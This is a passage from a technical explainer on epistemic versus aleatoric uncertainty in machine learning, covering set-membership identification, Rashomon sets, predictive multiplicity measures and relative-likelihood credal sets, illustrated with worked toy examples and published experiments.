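|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ 2e + L|xᵢ − xⱼ|

For the two points in the example, this means L must be at least 0.5 − e. Milanese and Novara compute this boundary for real data and call the combinations of L and e on the permitted side "validated". They stress that later data may still refute a validated combination. The data alone cannot determine L and e, because a steep function with precise measurements and a flatter one with imprecise measurements can fit equally well.

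They therefore also use outside knowledge. One of their examples is a water heater, with 3,000 readings of its temperature and control voltage. The sensor was accurate to ±0.5 °C, so they allowed an error of 0.5 plus a fraction of the reading. They set the fraction to 0.03, which gave the smallest prediction error on held-out data. A neural network fitted to the data had a maximum slope of 2.5, and they chose L = 2.7. On the last 1,000 readings, the typical (root mean square) error of the midpoint was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the neural network alone. These figures measure the midpoint's accuracy, not how often the intervals contained the true temperature.

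A single slope limit has to cover the steepest part of the function, which can make the intervals needlessly wide elsewhere. *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, a set of lecture slides by Novara, recommends fitting any convenient model first and then applying the method to what that model leaves unexplained. For the water heater, adding this correction to the neural network reduced the error to 0.70.

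Other procedures set the limits from the data. Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, fix e and choose L slightly above the smallest value that leaves a feasible function. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) estimates L first, then multiplies the smallest possible e by a safety factor just above 1. Both procedures ensure that the feasible set is not empty, so the data used to set the limits can no longer refute them.

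The smallest possible L also tends to be too low when data are scarce. With the two points of the example and e = 0, it is 0.5, and rounding it up to 0.55 gives the interval [0.45, 0.55] at x = 1. The interval is narrow because two points are little evidence of how steep the function can be. Estimating L from a small sample can therefore make the epistemic uncertainty look smallest when the engineer has very little information about the function.

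*Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes finding a suitable L as the main difficulty of the method. It analyses a rule from Calliess that raises L whenever new data require it, and proves that under bounded random noise the estimate approaches the best possible L as data accumulate. The rule has to allow for noise because if measurement error alone made the readings at two inputs 0.01 apart differ by 0.2, a naive estimate of the slope would be 20.

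### Noise without a bound

Many common noise models put no bound on the error. With Gaussian noise, an engineer might set the bound e at three standard deviations, but at least one error in 1,000 observations has a 93% chance of exceeding it. A single such error removes the true hypothesis from the feasible set.

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, solve this problem by limiting the errors jointly. In the simplest case, each observation is yᵢ = θzᵢ + wᵢ, where zᵢ is known, θ is the unknown parameter and wᵢ is noise, scaled to have variance 1. With N observations, they keep every θ for which

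[(y₁ − θz₁)² + … + (y_N − θz_N)²] / N ≤ (1 + κ/√N)²

The constant κ depends on the type of noise and the probability of failure the user accepts. For Gaussian noise and a 5% probability of failure, it is about 3.72. The largest average squared error allowed is then 1.88 with 100 observations and 1.08 with 10,000. Because this limit applies to the average, a single large error no longer excludes the true θ.

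The guarantee is weaker than with bounded noise, because the set contains the true parameters with at least 95% probability instead of with certainty. The errors must also be independent and zero on average, their variance must be known, and very large errors must be at least about as rare as under Gaussian noise. The system may be nonlinear, as long as the unknown parameters only multiply known functions.

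This set shrinks slowly. The average squared error is lowest at the least-squares estimate, where it is close to 1, and grows with the square of the distance from that estimate. The set extends to where the error reaches the limit, which is roughly 1 + 2κ/√N. Brändle and colleagues prove that the squared radius falls at least as fast as 1/√N, while the squared error of least squares typically falls as 1/N. At the 1/√N rate, halving the radius requires 16 times as much data. In their simulation of a three-parameter system, the volume of the set fell about a thousandfold as N rose from a thousand to ten million, which matches this rate.

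With enough data, a wrong assumed variance has visible effects. If the true variance is larger than assumed, the average squared error eventually exceeds the limit for every θ, and the set becomes empty. If the true variance is smaller, the set stops shrinking before it reaches a single point. Brändle and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear system with an assumed standard deviation of 0.10. The set kept shrinking when the true value was 0.10, became empty when it was 0.11, and did not converge to the true parameters when it was 0.09.

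They also simulated an oscillator with noise whose standard deviation was assumed to be 1 but was actually 1.1. Their set became empty, while an existing method for linear systems gave no warning. That method's set contained the true parameters in 93% of cases instead of the nominal 95%. They ran only 100 simulations for each noise level, so the gap could be due to chance, although assuming too low a variance should make that set too small. When the assumed variance was correct, the existing method converged faster.

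The warning can take a long time to appear. In the one-parameter case with κ = 3.72, the limit falls below 1.1² = 1.21 only after about 1,400 observations. Until then, the set may look normal even though the assumed variance is wrong.

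## Fit within a tolerance of the best model

No threshold fits data set B, because its papayas of softness 8 and 9 conflict, and a bound on each error does not help with yes-or-no labels. The learner can instead limit the average loss, and set the limit by what the best available hypothesis achieves. The hypotheses that pass this test form the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L* + ε}

Here L* is the lowest average loss of any hypothesis in H, and ε is the tolerance, which the user chooses. The set always contains the best hypothesis, so it is never empty. If L* and ε are both 0, the set is the version space.

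For data set B, thresholds 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 make one error in five. Thresholds 2, 3, 8 and 10 make two, and thresholds 0 and 1 make three. L* is therefore 0.2.

| Tolerance ε | Errors allowed | Thresholds kept | Predictions at softness 3 | Predictions at softness 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | All "not tasty" | 2 "tasty", 3 "not tasty" |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 to 10 | 1 "tasty", 8 "not tasty" | 4 "tasty", 5 "not tasty" |
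| 0.4 | 3 | 0 to 10 | 3 "tasty", 8 "not tasty" | 6 "tasty", 5 "not tasty" |

With a tolerance of 0, the learner has a definite answer at softness 3. Allowing one more error admits threshold 2, which predicts "tasty" there, so the learner no longer has a definite answer.

Threshold 8 gets both conflicting papayas wrong, so it fails at a tolerance of 0, although 7 and 9 pass. Mitchell's two boundary sets are therefore no longer enough to describe the survivors, since a hypothesis between two survivors may fail. The version space's guarantee that the true hypothesis survives is also lost, because the true threshold could be 8 if the newcomer wrote down both verdicts wrongly.

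### From Breiman's essay to a formal set

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 for the problem of deciding which model to believe about the world when many fit the data equally well. He suggested averaging them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, replied that this may leave the same problem, because many different averages may also fit equally well. They instead studied the whole set of well-fitting models to find out how much a good model has to rely on a given variable. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) adds that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer.

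### What the tolerance is measured from

Later definitions differ in their benchmark. Many measure the tolerance from a reference model, often the one already in use, because finding the best model in a large space can be impractical. Others fix the acceptable loss in advance. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) describes both approaches, and its version of the fixed limit applies to a sample of models from a randomised training procedure. The choice matters for data set B:

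| Benchmark | Highest loss allowed | Thresholds kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, tolerance 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 to 10 |
| Threshold 3 as reference, tolerance 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 to 10 |
| Fixed floor of 90% accuracy | 0.1 | None |

If the reference model is mediocre, other mediocre models can also fall within the tolerance. A fixed performance floor can leave the set empty, but the user then at least learns that no model in the hypothesis space is good enough.

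*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, compares models with each other rather than with a benchmark. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a tolerance on every chosen measure of performance. The measures can cover requirements other than accuracy, such as fairness, but the definition does not pick out a single set. With a tolerance of one percentage point, models with 90% and 91% accuracy can share a set, as can models with 91% and 92%, but models with 90% and 92% cannot.

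The loss can also be measured on different data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) distinguishes the set defined by the true distribution, which nobody can compute, from the set defined by a validation sample that the models did not train on. Held-out data are the better test when the hypothesis space is rich enough to contain rules that just memorise the training sample. The held-out labels then become part of the evidence used to decide which hypotheses count as consistent.

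The models that fall within the limit on a sample can also differ from those in the true set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) therefore raises the limit by an amount that depends on the sample size. Its theorem bounds the probability that the enlarged set misses a model in the true set.

### Measures of predictive multiplicity

Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models with similar overall performance give different predictions for the same input. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists three measures of it for models that output a label. The values below are for the five thresholds that make one error on data set B, with all ten grades of softness equally common.

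| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Share of inputs on which at least two members disagree | 0.5 |
| Discrepancy | Largest share of predictions that could change if one other member replaced the model in use | 0.3 if threshold 6 is in use |
| Pairwise disagreement | Chance that two randomly chosen members disagree, here averaged over all inputs | 0.24 |

Ambiguity is the probability of the region of disagreement, with the Rashomon set in place of the version space. Some of the five thresholds disagree at every softness grade from 5 to 9, which is half of the grades. Discrepancy is lower because no single replacement for threshold 6 changes the predictions at all five grades. Threshold 9 changes the most, at grades 7, 8 and 9.

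Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extend ambiguity and discrepancy to models that output risk estimates. They count a case when its estimate can change by at least a chosen amount. They point out that ambiguity would be the abstention rate of a system that declined to answer every disputed case.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure for a single person, the conflict ratio. It is the share of models that make the less common prediction for that person, and it ranges from 0 to 0.5. At softness 6, two of the five thresholds predict "tasty", so the ratio is 0.4. The paper also defines δ-ambiguity as the share of cases whose conflict ratio exceeds δ. For the five thresholds, δ-ambiguity falls from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.2 at δ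 = 0.3, because the conflict ratio exceeds 0.3 only at softness 6 and 7.

These measures react differently when the set grows. Adding a model can never lower ambiguity, because it cannot remove an existing disagreement. It can lower pairwise disagreement, though. For example, two models that always contradict each other have a pairwise disagreement of 1, and adding a copy of one of them reduces it to 2/3. The conflict ratio and pairwise disagreement also depend on how the models are weighted, and the usual choice is to weight them equally.

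### Listing the near-best models

For a few kinds of hypothesis a computer can find the complete set. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, name sparse decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, and linear models. For a linear model with squared loss the set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. With one parameter, predictions θz and a least-squares estimate θ̂, the average loss is

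L(θ) = L(θ̂) + m(θ − θ̂)²

where m is the average of z². The Rashomon set is therefore the interval θ̂ ± √(ε/m).

For most other models, a complete list is infeasible. Researchers instead sample near-best models or use an optimiser to search for ones with a particular property. Both methods give only a subset, so they can prove that a case is disputed but not that it is undisputed.

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much a subset misses. In one of their three data sets, a version of COMPAS with records of 6,907 US defendants, the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. They scored each decision tree by its accuracy minus 0.01 for every leaf, or end point. The best tree had three leaves, an accuracy of 65.4% and a score of 0.624. The TreeFarms algorithm found every tree within 0.05 of that score, more than two million in all. The researchers also trained trees in the ordinary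 way, varying the settings and giving each tree a different random draw from the training data. A set of 500 such trees had an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the full list.

The small set came within about 8% of the true ambiguity. It underestimated the ambiguity on all three data sets, because a subset can't have more ambiguity than the full set. For δ above 0, its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, partly because TreeFarms counts every tree equally while ordinary training produces some trees far more often than others. Different trees can also make identical predictions, so two million trees may represent far fewer hypotheses in the sense used here.

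A second experiment, on artificial data, showed that the random draws mattered. Half of the cases lay in a cluster where the two labels were equally likely and nothing in the input separated them. Ten thousand trees trained on the same 8,000 examples mostly agreed with one another in this cluster. Two hundred trees, each trained on 800 examples drawn at random from those 8,000, disagreed much more there.

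Frohnapfel and colleagues treat a conflict ratio of 0.5 as correct in that cluster. It would be wrong as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the labels there are random, with both equally likely, and someone who knew this would have nothing left to learn. Trees that must output a label turn this aleatoric uncertainty into disagreement, whereas good hypotheses that output probabilities would agree on about 0.5.

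The artificial data also show a risk of choosing the benchmark on held-out data. Chance decides half the cases, so no rule has an expected accuracy above about 75%, but the best tree scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test cases. Some of that score must be luck, and that luck raised the accuracy every other tree had to come close to.

### More good models, fewer disputes

A large Rashomon set can look like evidence of great uncertainty. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, using neural networks on five data sets. They trained pools of 100 networks, randomly varying either the starting weights, the order of the examples, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), or all three. For each of ten tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03, they kept the networks whose test accuracy was within that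 tolerance of the best in the pool.

On the three tabular data sets, pools with different example orders or dropout generally produced larger Rashomon sets and lower ambiguity, while pools with different starting weights often produced the smallest sets and the highest ambiguity. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ambiguity reached about 50% even though the networks' accuracies typically differed by less than half a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, ambiguity usually stayed below 20%.

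Extra members cannot lower ambiguity when one set contains the other, but Apicella and colleagues compared sets from different pools, so their result does not contradict this rule. Their "size" is the number of networks out of 100 that came close to the pool's best. It mainly reflects how tightly the accuracies cluster and is weak evidence of how many near-best networks exist. Counting good models is still a poor substitute for checking what they predict.

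In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found little disagreement in a real application. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, each with 43 features. They searched for simple scoring rules with whole-number weights that came within 0.01 of the best training loss and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs of the search produced 78 rules, which they tested on the 1,881 releases from 2019.

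Two randomly chosen rules agreed on a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, so the ambiguity was about 0.3. The rules' weights varied widely, so they were not near-copies of each other. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest agreement that a set of models can have. Suppose r of K models are wrong about a case. With only two labels, each wrong model disagrees with each right one, so r(K − r) pairs disagree. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. If μ is the average number of models wrong about a case and d is the fractional part of μ, then

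average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − d(1 − d)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The five best thresholds for data set B are each wrong about one of the five training examples, so K = 5, μ = 1 and the lower limit is 0.6. Their agreement on these examples is 0.84, because four of them make the same mistake, at softness 9. For 78 rules that are wrong about 35% of cases, roughly the test error of the scoring rules the search started from, the limit is 54%. The observed agreement was 91%, so the rules mostly made the same mistakes.

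No measure of disagreement can detect a mistake that all the models share. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree and still all be wrong.

In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo required that an adverse feature never lower the predicted risk. They suspect that this requirement and the limits on group differences removed many of the rules that would have disagreed. Their search also did not cover the whole Rashomon set, so an unexamined rule might still reverse a unanimous prediction. The COMPAS figure of 0.52 came from a looser tolerance and a complete list of the models within it. Both tend to raise ambiguity, so the difference between the two studies does not show that Catalan prisoners are easier to predict.

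### Ignorance and indifference

The tolerance has a large effect on the result, and the data don't determine which tolerance is right. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) applied several tolerances to models that predict when machines will fail. On one data set, the narrowest tolerance left a single model, and a tolerance of 0.10 left 11,328. At 0.05, ambiguity was already between 0.85 and 1 on every data set but one.

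The main objection to Rashomon sets as a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that a fixed tolerance keeps the set wide however much the learner knows, whereas epistemic uncertainty should vanish once the learner knows the right hypothesis. Suppose the true threshold is 5, all ten grades are equally common, and every verdict is correct. With unlimited data, the newcomer can work out that threshold 5 is never wrong and that thresholds 4 and 6 are each wrong about one grade in ten. A tolerance of 0.1 still keeps all three, and they still disagree at softness 5 and 6. They remain in the set because the tolerance treats two slightly worse rules as equivalent to the perfect one, not because the newcomer is ignorant of anything.

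Noise makes the problem worse. If each verdict is wrong with probability 0.4, misjudging a grade adds only 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02 to the expected loss. All eleven thresholds then have an expected loss within 0.1 of the best, and they disagree about every grade, although unlimited data would still identify threshold 5. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes noisy outcomes as one cause of large Rashomon sets. Under a fixed tolerance, aleatoric uncertainty can therefore be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty.

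The same thing happens in the linear model, where the width of the set can be calculated exactly. If m = 1 and ε = 0.01, the Rashomon set is θ̂ ± 0.1 for any number of observations. With noise of variance 1, the standard error of θ̂ is 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.001 after a million. After a million observations, the set therefore overstates the uncertainty about θ by a factor of 100.

In a very flexible hypothesis space, the set can even grow. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as any assignment of yes or no to N records. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of models within a fixed tolerance grows roughly as B^N, where B lies between 1 and 2 and increases with the tolerance. But the space has 2^N models in total, so the share within the tolerance shrinks towards zero whenever B is below 2.

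One remedy is to reduce the tolerance as data accumulate. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, note that the margin above the lowest observed loss is usually of order 1/√n for n examples, which is also the typical size of sampling error. If the newcomer uses exactly 1/√n, the tolerance is 0.1 after 100 papayas and 0.01 after 10,000. Even with the noisy verdicts, 0.01 is half the loss added by misjudging one grade, so threshold 5 will almost always be the only hypothesis within the tolerance. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) points to an older forecasting method, the Model Confidence Set of Hansen and colleagues, which keeps the models that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the best. For hypotheses that output probabilities, a limit on relative likelihood serves a similar purpose.

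Another remedy is to check the models where they disagree. When two models differ substantially over a region, at least one of them must be doing worse there than it could. Held-out labels from the region can show which one, and a method by Haghighat and colleagues then corrects its predictions. Thresholds 4 and 6 are equally accurate overall, but threshold 4 is wrong about papayas of softness 5 and threshold 6 is wrong about those of softness 6. Correcting these errors turns both into threshold 5. In Haghighat and colleagues' experiments, the method often brought disagreement close to zero without much loss of accuracy. Part of the drop in disagreement is automatic, since each correction also moves predictions towards the average of all the models.

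Defenders of a fixed tolerance can reply that they use it for a different purpose, to find out whether a decision about a person depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Ganesh and colleagues recommend multiplicity for studying how choices made during development affect outcomes, and ordinary uncertainty measures for deciding which data to collect. If a prison service would have accepted any of 78 scoring rules, a prisoner whom some of them rate as low risk has grounds for complaint that more data would not necessarily remove. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue on similar grounds that providers of high-risk systems have a reason to report conflict ratios, because the EU's AI Act asks them for information on accuracy for specific persons. For this purpose, the tolerance should reflect how much accuracy the institution would accept losing, and there is no reason for that amount to shrink as the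 sample grows.

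## Relative likelihood

A fixed tolerance takes no account of how much data the learner has. If the hypotheses predict probabilities, the learner can use a test that does. It starts from the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed labels. For independent examples this is a product:

p(D | h) = p(y₁ | x₁, h) × p(y₂ | x₂, h) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, h)

The relative likelihood of h compares this with the highest likelihood in the hypothesis space:

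γ(h) = p(D | h) / max p(D | h′), with the maximum over all h′ in H

The best-fitting hypothesis has a relative likelihood of 1. One that makes the data half as probable has a relative likelihood of 0.5. The likelihood cut at level α contains every hypothesis that reaches that level:

C_α = {h in H : γ(h) ≥ α}

In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) build their predictions from this set and trace the measure to a 1962 paper by Allan Birnbaum. They value it partly because, unlike Bayes' rule, it does not require the user to state how probable each hypothesis was before the data arrived.

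For a new input x, each hypothesis in the cut predicts a probability distribution over the labels, and these distributions form a credal set. According to *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), the randomness within each distribution captures the aleatoric uncertainty, and the extent of the set reflects the epistemic uncertainty. Credal sets are usually convex, meaning they also contain every weighted average of their members, which can include distributions that no hypothesis in the cut predicts.

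Lowering α can only add hypotheses, because every hypothesis that reaches a given threshold also reaches any lower one. The cuts are therefore nested, and so are their credal sets at every input. At α = 1, only the best-fitting hypotheses remain. As α approaches 0, the cut grows to include every hypothesis under which the data were possible.

### Six heads in ten tosses

Suppose a gambler tosses a coin ten times and sees six heads. If the chance of heads is a, the likelihood is a⁶(1 − a)⁴, which is highest at a = 0.6. The relative likelihood of a fair coin is

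γ(0.5) = 0.5¹⁰ / (0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.82

After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the relative likelihood of a fair coin is about 0.82, so the fair coin is included at a level of 0.8 but not at 0.9. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the proportion of heads is the same, but the relative likelihood of a fair coin falls to the tenth power of the earlier value, or about 0.13.

| Level α | Chances of heads kept after 6 heads in 10 | After 60 heads in 100 |
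|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.528 to 0.669 | 0.577 to 0.622 |
| 0.8 | 0.495 to 0.699 | 0.567 to 0.632 |
| 0.147 | 0.300 to 0.854 | 0.502 to 0.693 |

Löhr and colleagues use the ten tosses to show the drawback of a high level. The coin in their example is fair, so the narrow set at 0.9 excludes the true value of 0.5. This would happen often, because with ten tosses of a fair coin, the cut at 0.9 contains 0.5 only if exactly five land heads, which has a probability of 25%. The cut at 0.8 also allows four or six heads, which raises the probability to 66%.

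Before the first toss there are no data, so every chance of heads has a relative likelihood of 1. The cut at every level is then the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is the credal set of the untested coin.

The cut also stays wide when the learner has not yet seen an event but has had few chances to see it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that must judge the risk of crashing on certain stretches of road. After k passes without a crash, the best-fitting crash probability is 0, but the cut extends to 1 − α^(1/k). With α = 0.15, this upper limit is 0.85 after one pass, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

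### The link to confidence regions

The level 0.147 in the table comes from a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. Under regularity conditions, and with enough data, −2 log γ of the true hypothesis follows a chi-squared distribution. (All logarithms here are natural.) With one unknown parameter, this quantity stays below 3.84 in 95% of samples. Since e^(−3.84/2) ≈ 0.147, the hypotheses with γ above that level form approximately a 95% confidence region, which contains the true hypothesis in about 95% of repeated samples. By the same calculation, a level of 0.8 gives about 50% confidence and 0.9 gives about 35%.

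Ten tosses are too few for the approximation to be accurate. If a fair coin lands heads twice or eight times, the hypothesis that it is fair has a relative likelihood of 0.1455, just below the cut-off. The hypotheses above the cut-off therefore include the true one in only 89% of samples.

Coverage also depends on the number of parameters. With ten parameters, a cut at 0.147 contains the true combination only about 5% of the time, but the set of values its hypotheses predict at one input x can still contain the true value 95% of the time. This is because requiring a model to predict a particular value at x imposes one constraint, so the one-parameter threshold applies however many parameters the model has. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) rely on this in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*.

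These results become unreliable when a network has more parameters than training examples. Suppose 100 different inputs have labels decided by fair coin tosses. A network flexible enough to memorise them can give every observed label a probability close to 1, so its likelihood is also close to 1. The true hypothesis gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its relative likelihood is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is too low to be included at any level a user would choose.

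Sluijterman and colleagues try to avoid this problem by considering only networks that the training procedure can reach, given its length and regularisation. They prove that the one-parameter threshold still holds under certain assumptions, including that the truth is among the reachable networks. They acknowledge that the stated confidence may be inaccurate if these assumptions fail.

Their method, DeepLR, trains one network normally and makes two copies. For a new input x, it retrains both copies to keep their predictions on the training data while pushing the prediction at x up in one and down in the other. Blending the original with a copy in different proportions gives intermediate predictions, and the method keeps those whose relative likelihood is high enough. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, it gave intervals from 0 to 1 far from the data, where an ordinary group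 of networks predicted one class with near certainty. Because every new input requires two more training runs, they say the method takes too much computation for many applications.

### Translating one test into another

A likelihood cut is also a Rashomon set whose tolerance depends on the amount of data. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. If L(h) is the average log loss over n examples and L* is the lowest achievable, then

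γ(h) = e^(−n[L(h) − L*])

and therefore

γ(h) ≥ α exactly when L(h) ≤ L* + log(1/α)/n

At a level of 0.147, the tolerance is 0.019 with 100 examples and 0.00019 with 10,000. In both samples of tosses, the fair coin's average log loss is about 0.020 above the best. At a level of 0.8, the tolerance is 0.022 for ten tosses and 0.0022 for a hundred, so the fair coin is within the tolerance for the smaller sample but not for the larger one.

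This removes the main objection to a fixed tolerance. In the earlier example of a line with one unknown slope, a fixed tolerance gave θ̂ ± 0.1 for any number of observations. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the likelihood cut is

θ̂ ± √(2 log(1/α)/n)

At a level of 0.147 this is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or ±0.196 after 100 observations and ±0.00196 after a million.

The two strict tests from earlier sections are special cases. A hypothesis that predicts one label with certainty gives the data a probability of 1 if it fits every example and 0 otherwise. If any hypothesis fits, the cut at every level above 0 is the version space. If none fits, the relative likelihood is 0/0, which is undefined.

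Suppose each measurement error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. A reading then has probability density 1/(2e) if it lies within e of the prediction and 0 otherwise. Every function that stays within e of all n readings has the same likelihood, (1/(2e))ⁿ, however close it passes to them, and every other function has a likelihood of 0. So if at least one function is feasible, the cut at any level above 0 is the feasible set.

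Data set B needs a different noise model. Suppose the newcomer writes down the wrong verdict for 10% of papayas, so each threshold assigns probability 0.9 to the label it predicts and 0.1 to the other. Each additional label that a threshold mispredicts then divides its likelihood by nine.

| Thresholds | Errors in five | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 8, 10 | 2 | 0.111 |
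| 0, 1 | 3 | 0.012 |

A level of 0.15 keeps thresholds 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and a level of 0.1 keeps 2 to 10. These are the Rashomon sets with tolerances of 0 and 0.2. At the stricter level, all five thresholds predict a probability of 0.1 that the recorded verdict at softness 3 is "tasty". That 10% is aleatoric, since it comes only from slips of the pen. At softness 6, some of the five predict 0.1 and others 0.9, so there is epistemic uncertainty as well. Making this credal set convex would add values such as 0.5, which none of the thresholds predicts.

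In general, if a fraction q of labels is wrong and q is below a half, a cut allows up to

log(1/α) / log((1 − q)/q)

errors more than the best hypothesis makes, rounded down to a whole number. This limit does not grow with the sample. With 40% of verdicts wrong, a level of 0.1 allows five extra errors. If the true threshold is 5 and the newcomer has tasted 10,000 papayas, about 1,000 of them have softness 5. Threshold 4 should disagree with about 600 of those verdicts and threshold 5 with about 400. The difference of 200 errors easily excludes threshold 4, whereas a fixed tolerance of 0.1 on the expected loss kept it.

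The answer depends on getting the noise rate right. If the newcomer assumes that 30% of verdicts in data set B are wrong, even the worst thresholds have a relative likelihood of 0.18, so a level of 0.15 keeps all eleven. That level also keeps all eleven if the newcomer does not know the rate and uses, for each threshold, the rate up to 50% that makes its likelihood highest. The relative likelihoods are then 1, 0.42 and 0.38.

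Enlarging the hypothesis space can also shrink the cut, though it never removes members from a version space. Suppose the newcomer admits one more rule, under which papayas are tasty at softness 5 to 8 and again at 10. This rule fits all five examples, so the likelihoods of the other rules are now measured relative to its likelihood. With 10% of verdicts wrong, the five best thresholds drop to a relative likelihood of 0.111, and a level of 0.15 removes them all. The disagreement at softness 6 disappears, although the newcomer has tasted no more papayas.

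### Networks stopped at chosen likelihoods

Nobody can list all the neural networks in a likelihood cut. Training several networks in the usual way samples the cut poorly, because they all tend to end up close to the best fit. Löhr and colleagues spread the sample out in four steps.

1. Train a reference network with settings known to work well, and treat its likelihood as the maximum.
2. Choose α and space target levels evenly between α and 1. With α = 0.2 and four networks besides the reference, the targets could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
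3. Start each new network with a strong bias towards one class by adding 100 to that class's score. Different networks favour different classes. Train each one until its relative likelihood reaches its target, then stop.
4. For a new input, record the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within these intervals.

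The biased start, called ToBias, makes the networks certain of different classes before training, so the credal set covers every possible distribution. The set should shrink as the networks learn.

To test whether the credal sets contained the truth, the researchers needed images with known label probabilities. They used CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes, with about 51 human labels for each test image. If 40 of 50 people label an image "cat", its "true" probability of "cat" is 0.8. Coverage is the share of test images whose true distribution lies in the credal set. The width below is the average length of the probability interval for a class, and equals 1 minus the paper's efficiency score.

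The last column reports a different task, distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set) by their epistemic uncertainty. The researchers measured this uncertainty with an entropy-based summary of the credal set. AUROC is the probability that a random house number receives a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

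| Level α | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Average width on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.050 | 0.948 |
| 0.95 | 0.543 | 0.080 | 0.917 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.106 | 0.906 |
| 0.6 | 0.634 | 0.138 | 0.862 |
| 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.176 | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.234 | 0.582 |

Lowering the level widens the sets and makes them more likely to contain the truth, as with the coin. The trade-off was harsher on ChaosNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and people often disagree. Lowering the level from 1.0 to 0.2 there raised coverage from 0.246 to 0.851, but it also raised the average width from 0.243 to 0.688.

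Coverage also depends on how the credal set fills the space between the networks' predictions. Löhr and colleagues built credal sets in two ways from ordinary groups of networks on CIFAR-10, both with an average width of 0.037. Coverage was 0.450 when the set contained every distribution within the class intervals, and zero when it contained only weighted averages of the predictions. Much of the coverage in the table may therefore come from distributions that no network in the sample predicted.

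### Why the strictest level detects best

Detecting unfamiliar images requires more disagreement about them than about familiar ones. At low levels, the sample includes poorly trained networks, which disagree about familiar images too. At a level of 0.2, the weakest network classified 49% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.5% for the reference. Familiar images already have wide credal sets at that level, so the sets for house numbers can't be much wider. The half-trained networks have probably also kept some of their initial bias, and disagreement caused by that bias doesn't reflect the evidence.

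It is more surprising that level 1.0 works at all. If a single hypothesis has the highest likelihood, the cut at 1 contains only that hypothesis, so the spread is zero for every image and the AUROC should be 0.5. In the experiment, however, level 1.0 was 20 networks trained to almost the same likelihood from different starting points. All were between 93% and 95% accurate, but they had learned to treat unfamiliar images differently from one another. They were in effect an ordinary group of networks with unusual starting points. An ordinary group scored 0.957 on the same task, slightly better than the 0.948 at level 1.0, so the likelihood levels did not improve the detection of house numbers.

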